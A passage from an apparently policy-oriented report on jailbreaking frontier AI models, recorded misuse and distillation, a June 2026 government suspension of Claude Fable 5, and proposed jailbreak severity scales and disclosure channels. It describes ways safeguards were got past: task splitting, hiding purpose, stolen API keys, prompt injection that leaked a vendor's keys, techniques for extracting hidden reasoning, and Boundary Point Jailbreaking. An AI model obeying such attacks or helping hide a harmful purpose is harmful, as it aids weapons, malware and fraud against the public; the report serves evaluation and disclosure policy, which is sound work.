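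Anthropic then put a more practical version online for a week in February 2025 and challenged people to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Four of the 339 participants got answers to all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The first result was therefore partly due to a classifier so strict that few customers would have accepted it.

The 2026 successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, adds probes like the one in Fable 5's cyber screen. Anthropic reported that about 1,700 hours of attacks on it exposed one high-risk weakness. Timm and colleagues attribute the strong results of Claude and GPT in their test to more than a year of work on layered defences like these. Researchers have also automated the search for inputs that get past classifiers, using only the attacked system's responses.

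### When attackers keep trying

Repeating a harmful request rarely gets a harmful answer from the models FAR.AI tested. Timm and colleagues sent each of their 360 requests ten times without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 gave at least one harmful answer to 15 of the requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Fable 5 to none.

Repeating a jailbreak attempt is more productive, because even a low success rate adds up. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes the chance that one attempt breaks a model's safeguards, using both single messages and conversations. These are its figures for three models released in November 2026:

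| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

An attack's success rate per attempt doesn't show whether a model is vulnerable to a universal jailbreak like FAR.AI's, a single technique that works on most requests. Attacks could succeed once in every 70 attempts even if no such technique exists.

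If *p* is the chance of a break on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one break in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At the 1.4% attack success rate for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.986^50). At Gemini 4 Neon's 5.7%, the chance is about 95%.

Real attempts aren't independent, however. The 1.4% is an average over different attacks and requests, some much more likely to work than others. Suppose attacks succeed 14% of the time on one request in ten and never on the other nine. The average is still 1.4%, but an attacker who makes 50 attempts at one randomly chosen request has only about a 10% chance of succeeding. But an attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than the simple formula suggests, because later attempts are stronger than earlier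 ones.

Success was unevenly spread in Gray Swan's November 2026 contest. Its 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, 2.8% of which broke a model. Only 1,179 participants (26%) broke any model, and they averaged about 133 breaks each. If every message had had the same 2.8% chance of success, almost everyone who sent the average of more than 1,200 messages would have broken a model. Many of those who broke none may have given up after a few messages, but differences in skill probably matter too. A person who finds one working jailbreak can also use it repeatedly.

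An earlier contest, which targeted agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks), had a similar overall break rate. Gray Swan (2025) reports 62,000 breaks in 1.8 million attempts, or about 3.4%, in this month-long challenge with the UK AI Security Institute.

On a commercial service, the provider can also ban an attacker before they succeed. Let *b* be the chance that a failed attempt costs the attacker their account. The chance of a break within *n* attempts, before any ban, is then

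*p*(1 − *r*^*n*) / (1 − *r*), where *r* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)

If *p* is 1.4% and *b* is 5%, the chance of success within 50 attempts falls from 51% to about 21%, because the average account lasts only about 15 attempts. With three accounts, an attacker's chance rises back to about 51%. The 5% is an illustration, since providers don't publish how often they catch a failed attempt.

### Whether the answers are any use

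A jailbroken answer can be detailed and still wrong. Timm and colleagues counted an answer as a success only if it complied, addressed the request and contained at least half of the harmful content on a checklist. They didn't test whether the answers were accurate or would have helped anyone carry out an attack.

The checklists also measure accuracy poorly. The team built them from the answers of a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so an answer that repeated DeepSeek's mistakes could score well. Subject experts reviewed the technical requests, but red-teamers without that expertise checked the answers.

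Earlier researchers found that jailbreaks could make a model's answers worse, an effect they called the "jailbreak tax". A roundabout prompt or a disguised question can distract a model from the problem it is meant to solve. But Timm and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which the tax disappears as models become more capable, so developers can't count on jailbroken answers being poor.

Some evidence from outside the laboratory supports this. The Next Web reports that biology and terrorism experts examined some real chatbot conversations and judged the information dangerously accurate. Their judgment is more direct evidence than an automatic score, but they saw only some of the conversations, and an attacker needs more than accurate information.

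Success rates can also be too high because the test questions are fairly harmless. If a benchmark question can be answered with information from any library, a model that answers it has not necessarily failed. A question may also sound dangerous only because of the purpose the user states. Timm and colleagues give the example of someone asking how to get a gun to shoot a crowd. Without the stated purpose, this is an ordinary question about buying a gun. Jailbreaks often work by hiding the purpose, so a tester can count the answer to an ordinary question as a success.

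The team tried to avoid this in half of its requests by choosing technical details with little or no legitimate use, and two experts reviewed each one. In chemistry and explosives, the experts partly disagreed about which requests were clearly harmful, because the same materials and methods have industrial uses. The scores may therefore overstate how serious some of the successes in those domains are.

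Timm and colleagues also asked the models whether each request was harmful, and the answer was almost always yes. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team counted any blocked question as a "harmful" verdict. A service that blocks everything on a sensitive subject would therefore appear to rate every item in the benchmark as harmful. Stronger evidence is that the models nearly always refused the same requests without a jailbreak, though a model can refuse harmless questions too.

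Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes the company's Safety Index, launched on December 1, 2026, which combines four public tests with a new one that uses common jailbreak techniques. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns. Its score combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones on the same subjects, and gives more weight to the refusals. The index includes harmless requests because otherwise a model that refused everything would come first.

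The index tests closed models through their developers' services, with any classifiers the developers run, and tests open-weight models locally without classifiers. This fairly reflects what an attacker faces in each case. But the overall score doesn't measure resistance to jailbreaks, because a model can gain points by answering more harmless questions while its safeguards stay just as easy to break.

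## Recorded misuse and model copying

People who misuse commercial models usually reach them the way other customers do, by sending text and reading the answers. In the cases AI companies have published, attackers put much of their effort into getting accounts and hiding their purpose. The largest recorded operations are attempts to copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers.

Most of this evidence comes from threat reports, in which providers describe misuse they have detected and stopped. The most detailed recent one is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026.

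### A sample of cases by access

The table sorts some of Anthropic's cases by the main access or method the attacker used, though several attackers combined methods.

| Access or method | Attacker | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | Political campaigner in Kenya | Claude wrote batches of 50 tweets meant to look like spontaneous public opinion |
| Role-play set up in a system prompt | Operator of more than 20 dating apps | Over 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks |
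| Splitting a task | Malware developer in Iran | Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards did less well on small pieces of the same work |
| Splitting a task and hiding its purpose | Weapons group in northern Yemen | Claude helped write guidance software, and the group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success |
| Stolen API keys | French-speaking hacktivist | The attacker got inside at least 14 of 42 targets |
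| Resold accounts | Customer of an unauthorised reseller | Claude drafted a grant application for research on smallpox-related viruses in about an hour |
| Models on the attacker's own hardware | Consultant working for Mali's intelligence service | Claude helped build a phone-surveillance system that runs on local models, so banning the account didn't stop it |
| Open-weight model with safeguards removed | None in this sample | |
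| Gradients, log-probabilities or a fine-tuning service | None in this sample | |

Most of these attackers had little need for advanced techniques. They wanted programming, writing or translation that a model would normally provide, and their purpose made it harmful. The dating-app operator's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled.

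Google's evidence also includes misuse through ordinary access. SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026) reports that some malware, while running, called Gemini's API to request code for particular tasks.

An API key is a code that lets a program use a customer's account. When someone steals a key, the victim pays for the thief's queries, and the provider's logs attribute them to the victim. The hacktivist in the table scanned public software packages for exposed keys and spread requests across the keys, so that the attacks blended in with the owners' normal traffic. An account check at the start of a request does little to stop someone using a real customer's key.

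A stolen key can also give an attacker access to a more restricted tier. One Russian-speaking attacker hid instructions in material that an AI vendor's automated testing system would read, and the system revealed its keys. The attacker then tried similar methods on about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never did.

### Switching models and replacing accounts

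Several attackers responded to strong safeguards by using another model. One platform gave virologists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it, and sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weaker models. The company attributes this choice to the biology classifiers on its stronger models.

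OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes similar behaviour, with a growing number of attackers who appeared to use several models. In such cases, a safeguard deprives the attacker only of the difference in quality between the protected model and the best available substitute. That difference could still matter a great deal. Anthropic judged that the weaker models gave the bird flu researcher limited help, mostly with data analysis and study design.

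Attackers can also get around bans. Anthropic banned the virology platform's accounts in May 2026, and the operator was back within days. Lawfare describes a supply chain that gets people in China access to American models. Intermediaries register accounts in bulk, provide foreign phone numbers and forge identity documents. If those fail, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit real people to complete the checks in person. An attacker can therefore pay to get around even fairly demanding identity checks.

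### Why distillation needs only text

Distillation, or training a "student" model on a stronger model's answers, is the main recorded form of extraction. Unlike parameter extraction, it works with ordinary text.

Suppose the strong model gives answer *y* to prompt *x* with probability *q*(*y* | *x*), and the student gives it with probability *p_θ*(*y* | *x*). Training the student on the strong model's answers minimises the average of −log *p_θ*(*y* | *x*). For a given prompt, that average equals

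*H*(*q*) + *KL*(*q* ‖ *p_θ*)

The first term measures how varied the strong model's answers are, which the student can't change. The second measures how far the student's probabilities are from the strong model's, and is zero only when the two match. If the strong model answers "yes" 70% of the time, a thousand samples will contain about 700 yeses. The student's loss on those samples will be lowest when it also answers "yes" about 70% of the time, so the attacker doesn't need to see any log-probabilities.

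A distiller would usually collect answers to many different prompts and rely on the student model to generalise. This requires a large supply of realistic prompts, and some companies seem to have used their own customers' requests. Anthropic reports that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, silently forwarded customers' requests to Claude, showed them Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Xiaomi replayed its users' conversations through Claude.

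A distiller may not need an account. According to Anthropic, SenseTime, another Chinese company, paid data vendors for transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Rate limits and bans can't affect a company that buys answers the provider has already given to someone else.

### What hidden reasoning withholds

When a model reasons before answering, its final answer may contain only a small part of what would be useful for training another model. The answer to a hard mathematics problem might be a single number, while the reasoning contains the attempts, checks and corrections that led to it. A student model trained only on the number has to learn the method without examples of it. Providers therefore hide the reasoning or show only a summary.

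Anthropic describes several ways that companies tried to get around this:

- **Reconstruction.** DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. The result may differ from the reasoning Claude actually used, but could still be good training material.
- **Visible reasoning.** Alibaba added an instruction to each request that made Claude write its reasoning in the visible part of the answer.
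- **Replay.** Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the coded reference that Claude's API returns in place of its reasoning, then started a new session and got Claude to turn it back into text.

One company tested more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the ones that worked in a larger campaign. This was close to the automated jailbreak searches that researchers run, except that an actual attacker ran it and the target was the model's reasoning. The company needed only a text interface and enough accounts.

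### Anthropic's account and query counts

Anthropic made its first large disclosure in February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) to three Chinese companies, which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total. The September report described larger campaigns.

| Company | Period | Exchanges (at least) | Accounts |
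|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed February 2026 | 150,000 | Included in the 24,000 |
| Moonshot | Disclosed February 2026 | 3.4 million | Included in the 24,000 |
| MiniMax | Disclosed February 2026 | 13 million | Included in the 24,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March to April 2026 | 400,000 | More than 1,500 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | 151 million | More than 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | 23 million | 5,380 during one ten-day period |
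| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days, June to July 2026 | 3.4 million | 273 during one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 14 days, July 2026 | 12.1 million | No figure |

Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 860 per account, which is heavy use that a provider could look for. But Moonshot sent almost 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days, an average of fewer than six per account per day. Only a very strict limit on each account would stop that, so the provider has to recognise that the accounts belong together.

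The totals don't show how much training data the companies obtained, because Alibaba also used Claude to build its research software and Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. The totals also cover different periods, and Anthropic may have become better at detecting these campaigns, so the rise since February doesn't measure growth in distillation.

Even so, the quantities could be useful. If each Alibaba exchange produced a 1,000-token answer, the total would be about 151 billion tokens. That is a small share of the trillions used in a large model's initial training, but a lot for the later stages that teach reasoning and tool use.

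### The US advisory of September 8

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The six are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies said the distillation had involved billions of tokens over millions of exchanges with Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

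The agencies also disputed DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training its V3 model, because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the American models that DeepSeek allegedly used for V3 and its reasoning model R1. But most of them, including Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, came out after DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, so they could have helped only with later versions. An earlier observation by Microsoft is more relevant to the original versions. Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API.

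The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld points out that they offered no direct evidence of state direction. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman called the accusations a deliberate attack on the country's AI development, and that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

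Google's *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (2026) focuses less on China and describes frequent extraction attempts by private companies "all over the world".

### How much does distillation explain?

Distillation is common and isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' answers to build competitors. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July 2026. That description is fair, and American companies distil their own models too, but the defence doesn't address the complaints about fake accounts, stolen keys and forwarding customers' data without telling them.

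People also disagree about how much distillation has helped. An unnamed US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last.

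The number of exchanges doesn't show how much of a Chinese model's ability came from Claude. The best test would be to train the same model with and without the distilled data and compare the results. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can bring significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. This makes a substantial benefit plausible but doesn't measure the benefit to any particular model.

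Reuters reports that distillation could undercut US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, because developers can draw on American models' abilities. But Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for those restrictions, because distilling at scale also requires advanced chips. Both could be true if distillation reduces the need for chips without removing it.

There is also evidence of distillation from outside the American companies and government. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents for its November story. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found Chinese military researchers training systems on OpenAI's and Anthropic's outputs, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Such documents are good evidence that distillation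 happens, but they don't confirm Anthropic's query counts.

### What the records miss

Providers choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says its September cases are the most notable and novel it found, not typical ones. So the table above can't show how common each method is. Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI to write malware or other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Those figures cover only the people Anthropic caught, who may be less careful than the ones it missed.

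Each provider also sees mainly its own service. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) covers somewhat more, because it also draws on break-ins investigated by Google's Mandiant unit. But nobody routinely sees what people do with downloaded models. Someone who removes a model's refusals and runs it at home leaves no provider logs, so the table's empty row for such models is very weak evidence that attackers don't use them.

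The absence of gradients and log-probabilities from the records also may not mean that attackers didn't use them. Gradient searches run offline, so a readable prompt developed using an open model's weights would look to the provider like one written by hand. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude's log-probabilities, so it is unlikely to have recorded an attack that used them. Evidence of attacks through log-probabilities or fine-tuning services would more likely come from OpenAI or Google, which have offered both.

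Companies also have commercial reasons to present the evidence in a particular way. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for export controls. It bases its attributions partly on internet addresses, payment details and account data that outsiders can't examine. A public trial could test such evidence, but the 2024 US indictment that Axios mentions concerns a former Google engineer accused of stealing trade secrets, which is a different kind of copying.

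Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. Its newest safeguards may be part of the reason, since Zhipu's staff switched from Fable to models they thought had weaker protections. But Fable 5 came out on June 9, so attackers had less than three months to misuse it before the reporting period ended.

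## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the scoring of jailbreaks

In June 2026, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 after learning of a reported jailbreak in which Amazon researchers got past the model's safeguards with prompts alone. The model was off the market for almost three weeks. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and the industry had no agreed scale for judging it. Several organisations have since proposed scales.

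### The suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. On June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the directive as the first use of export control powers to restrict an AI model.

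On June 26, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. In a letter that day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" in the negotiations, *Fable's return and fallout* reports. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Before that, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had reviewed the safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*.

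### What the researchers reported

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest public description of what Amazon's researchers found. They prompted Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic had earlier described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it. The company said the flaws in the demonstration it reviewed were minor, fairly simple and already known.

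CNAS and Anthropic differ on some basic facts. CNAS writes that officials heard of jailbreaks by researchers at Amazon "and several other companies", while Anthropic understood that the government had received one potential jailbreak. CNAS also says the order came after Anthropic didn't immediately fix the problem and disable access. Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence, and that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern.

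Officials gave the public little detail either. The administration called the source a "highly credible trusted partner", which is a reason to take the report seriously but doesn't show how severe the jailbreak was. Officials and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed about its severity, according to Politico reporting summarised in The Executive Brief's *White House and Anthropic pivot from export controls to AI security benchmarks*.

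The government had some reason to worry. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share weights, so a jailbreak that got past all of Fable's cyber safeguards would have given the public something close to Mythos.

### How serious was it?

Anthropic's main argument is that weaker models could do the same things. In its tests, models including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model.

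Anthropic also argues that the technique only got answers to requests within a "safety margin", meaning probably harmless requests that its classifiers block so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak can therefore get an answer that the classifier was meant to block without getting anything dangerous. Anthropic treats these minor jailbreaks as less serious than narrow harmful or universal ones.

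This is a good argument about what the researchers obtained but a weaker one about what the technique could have obtained, because someone who finds and reports a few simple flaws hasn't necessarily tested how far the method goes. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its posts omit the prompts, the codebase, the number of attempts and the number of false vulnerabilities each model reported. False reports matter because a model that finds a real flaw among fifty imaginary ones is much less useful than one that finds it straight away.

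The exploit code is harder to dismiss as an intrusion into the safety margin. In its later description of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic puts exploit development in a "high-risk dual use" category that it expects to block, and puts finding flaws that other models can also find in the low-risk category. So the safeguards probably failed in that one case, even if the code gave an attacker nothing new.

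The outside evidence is mixed:

- **CAISI.** Its researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. That is a notable view from a body inside the department that issued the order, but the public has it only in Anthropic's words. Strong safeguards can also have a gap.
- **The UK AI Security Institute.** CNAS notes that, according to Fable 5's model card, the institute built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic nevertheless said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Both statements can be true if the institute's method worked on too few kinds of task to count as universal.
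- **FAR.AI.** Its July results, announced in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, included no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. A test for universal jailbreaks can easily miss a narrow one.

On the public evidence, Anthropic's view that the jailbreak was narrow seems more likely to be right. Anthropic now lets Fable 5.1 users at every access level look for vulnerabilities in source code, which is most of what the researchers needed the jailbreak to do. But nearly all the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a financial interest in putting the model back on sale.

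### The new classifier

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported behaviour and says it stops that specific technique in over 99% of cases. The company says that in the remaining cases the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure doesn't measure how well the classifier handles other techniques.

The new classifier also made Fable 5 less useful by flagging more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't say how many more, so outsiders can't weigh the increase against the block rate.

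If Anthropic's comparison is right, the security benefit was also small. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration, so an attacker whose request was blocked might have got much the same help from Opus 4.8. The classifier would help more if the technique could also uncover harder flaws.

### Anthropic's severity scale

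After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had worked on with partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | What lowers the score | What raises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools can already do it | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
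| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or attack types it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the technique | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

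Call the four scores *c*, *b*, *w* and *d*. The initial level is

CJS-0 if *c* = 0, and otherwise the band that contains *c* + *b* + *w* + *d*

Assessors can raise this level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow technique has uncovered a critical flaw in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with others.

Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Adding the scores makes sense on such a scale. If each score is roughly the logarithm of some underlying factor, adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the factors:

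log *C* + log *B* + log *W* + log *D* = log(*C* × *B* × *W* × *D*)

The special rule for capability gain also fits this reading, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new adds no risk, however easy it is to use. The Amazon technique would be CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison is right. Anthropic and the government therefore disagreed mostly about the first axis, and applying the scale can't settle that disagreement without evidence about what other models can do.

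### The same jailbreak at two dates

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in widely used Java software. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell that month and no other tool could have, the attacker would have gained a way into a vast number of systems, so the capability gain would be high. The technique might score zero for breadth if it worked only on that flaw, but an assessor could raise the final level because the flaw was so serious.

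If someone jailbreaks a present-day model and gets it to find the same flaw, the jailbreak is CJS-0. Every vulnerability scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero. The model has done the same thing in both cases, but public tools have improved.

This is a sensible way to measure added risk, but it can make a developer's safeguards look better when they haven't improved. When a rival releases a stronger model, a jailbreak of Fable 5 may receive a lower severity score because attackers have an alternative. The draft also leaves open whether the comparison should include jailbroken versions of other models. If assessors count what a jailbroken Grok 4.5 can do, that model's weak safeguards would lower the severity scores of jailbreaks on better-protected models.

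### Where access enters the scale

None of the four axes measures what access an attack needs. This omission matters little for the Amazon technique, which needed only prompts, but it would matter for some other published attacks.

Jailbreak-tuning requires access to a fine-tuning service. On a strong model, it could score highly on all four axes because it unlocks most of the model's abilities, works across many tasks, takes little effort and is public. If a provider closed its fine-tuning service, none of those scores would fall, even though new attackers could no longer use the method there. Assessors could mark the jailbreak as fixed. But if the provider kept the service open for a few vetted customers, the scale would have no obvious place to record that restriction.

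The scale fits some attacks that use log-probabilities better than others. If an attacker uses log-probabilities to find a string that then works as ordinary text, only the person who searches for the string needs access to them. The difficulty of the search lowers the discoverability score, but the finished string can still score highly for ease. If every new request needs its own search, every user of the attack needs log-probabilities, and the scale doesn't measure how many people have them.

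The scale works best for attacks that need only text throughout. One example is Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which the UK AI Security Institute developed in February 2026. As CNAS explains, the method adds random distortions to a batch of refused prompts until some get through. The attacker uses the share that gets through as a score and tries to keep it high while removing the distortions. Developing the attack takes work, but anyone who obtains the finished text can use it, and the scale treats the two separately.

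The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws, records whether an attacker can work over a network or must be physically present, and what account privileges they need first. CJS could similarly add a fifth factor for the share of likely attackers who have the required access. This factor would need a stopping rule like the one for capability gain, since an attack that nobody has the access to perform poses no immediate risk.

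### Other proposed scales

CNAS proposed its own four axes on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline. They overlap with Anthropic's:

| What it measures | Anthropic's axis | CNAS's axis |
|---|---|---|
| Danger of what the jailbreak makes available | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| Range of requests it works on | Breadth | Universality |
| Effort needed to use it | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
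| How widely attackers can get it | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| Whether it works in one exchange, a conversation or a long agent task | No separate axis | Depth |

CNAS's version handles access somewhat better, because diffusion covers how many people can reproduce a jailbreak as well as how many can obtain it. A method that only vetted customers could use would score low on diffusion even if its inventor had published it. Depth is also useful for cyberattacks, which often take many steps, because a jailbreak that works for one answer may fail when an agent has to keep working for hours.

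In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, followed with a CVSS-style system that rates jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and how easy they are to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). These criteria closely match Anthropic's first three axes, so the industry may be settling on a common approach.

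0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives more weight to how many models and vendors a technique affects. Neither Anthropic nor CNAS gives this count its own axis. It is useful for deciding whom to warn, but it is a poor guide to severity by itself, because a technique that gets mildly rude text from ten models is less dangerous than one that gets expert hacking help from a single model.

A severity score also doesn't determine how to respond. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws lessons from CVSS, from EPSS, which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, and from SSVC, which helps an organisation decide what to do about it. CNAS lists responses ranging from a patch to identity checks and withdrawal of the model. With Fable 5, the government went almost directly to the most drastic of these.

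### Developers grading their own failures

A published scale is of limited use if the model's developer decides the score. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers usually grade reported jailbreaks themselves, often against criteria that outsiders can't see. Developers like to advertise that their models withstand testing, so they have a reason to score jailbreaks too low. They may also fear that a written record of a flaw would help someone sue them.

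CJS partly addresses this criticism because its criteria are public and assessors can't lower the calculated level. But someone still has to choose the four scores, and the choice of comparison tools can determine whether capability gain is zero. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic ran that comparison itself.

Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, and says that companies listen even to its findings but dispute their severity, set their own timetables and don't guarantee a fix. Individual researchers have fewer options. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

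Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report jailbreaks. For jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, both companies required researchers to be admitted to a programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that the company has fixed. The terms also do not make clear whether a researcher may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Google, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

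Some secrecy is necessary, since publishing a working jailbreak for weapons information before the developer fixes it could get people killed. But that doesn't justify a permanent ban on saying a flaw existed. A company can accept looser terms, as Anthropic did with the channel it opened for Fable 5's cyber jailbreaks. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement, publish it after coordinating the timing, and tell other affected vendors. The channel pays nothing, however, and doesn't cover biology or chemistry.

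### Independent reporting channels

Researchers were asking for a better system for reporting flaws well before the suspension. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises a proposal by 34 authors for a standard report form, legal protection for good-faith testers, and rewards for finding flaws. The proposal also includes a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass reports to everyone affected, because researchers often tell only one developer or nobody.

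Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar clearinghouse that would also grade jailbreaks. It would notify all affected companies and the relevant government bodies at the same time, allow a limited period for fixes, and then let the researcher publish. It would release figures on how often each model fails and how long its developer takes to respond. Until such a body exists, they want companies to publish their grading criteria and let researchers appeal to an independent expert.

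CNAS would give the job to the government. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, and test them on models from across the industry. Reproducing the variants would have been especially useful in June because it could have shown whether the Amazon technique went beyond simple flaws. Testing other models would have independently checked Anthropic's comparison.

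Government testers can get classified information and early access to models, but the government was a party to the Fable 5 dispute. A clearinghouse would be more independent, though Barton-Cooper and Gleave expect the developers to fund its rewards. Either body would hold a collection of working jailbreaks that criminals and foreign intelligence services would want to steal.

Parts of such a system already exist. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have shared collections of jailbreaks with each other, according to its *Progress Update*, but outside researchers can't use that arrangement to report a flaw. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, which has coordinated fixes for ordinary software since 1988. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider the tool a concrete first step, but it depends on AI companies choosing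 to take part.

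## What the evidence implies for access, interfaces and release

Reporting a jailbreak helps only if the developer can still fix the model, and a developer can fix only the copies it controls. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) made that control the basis of a general policy. Under structured access, people use a model through a controlled interface, without getting enough information to copy or alter it.

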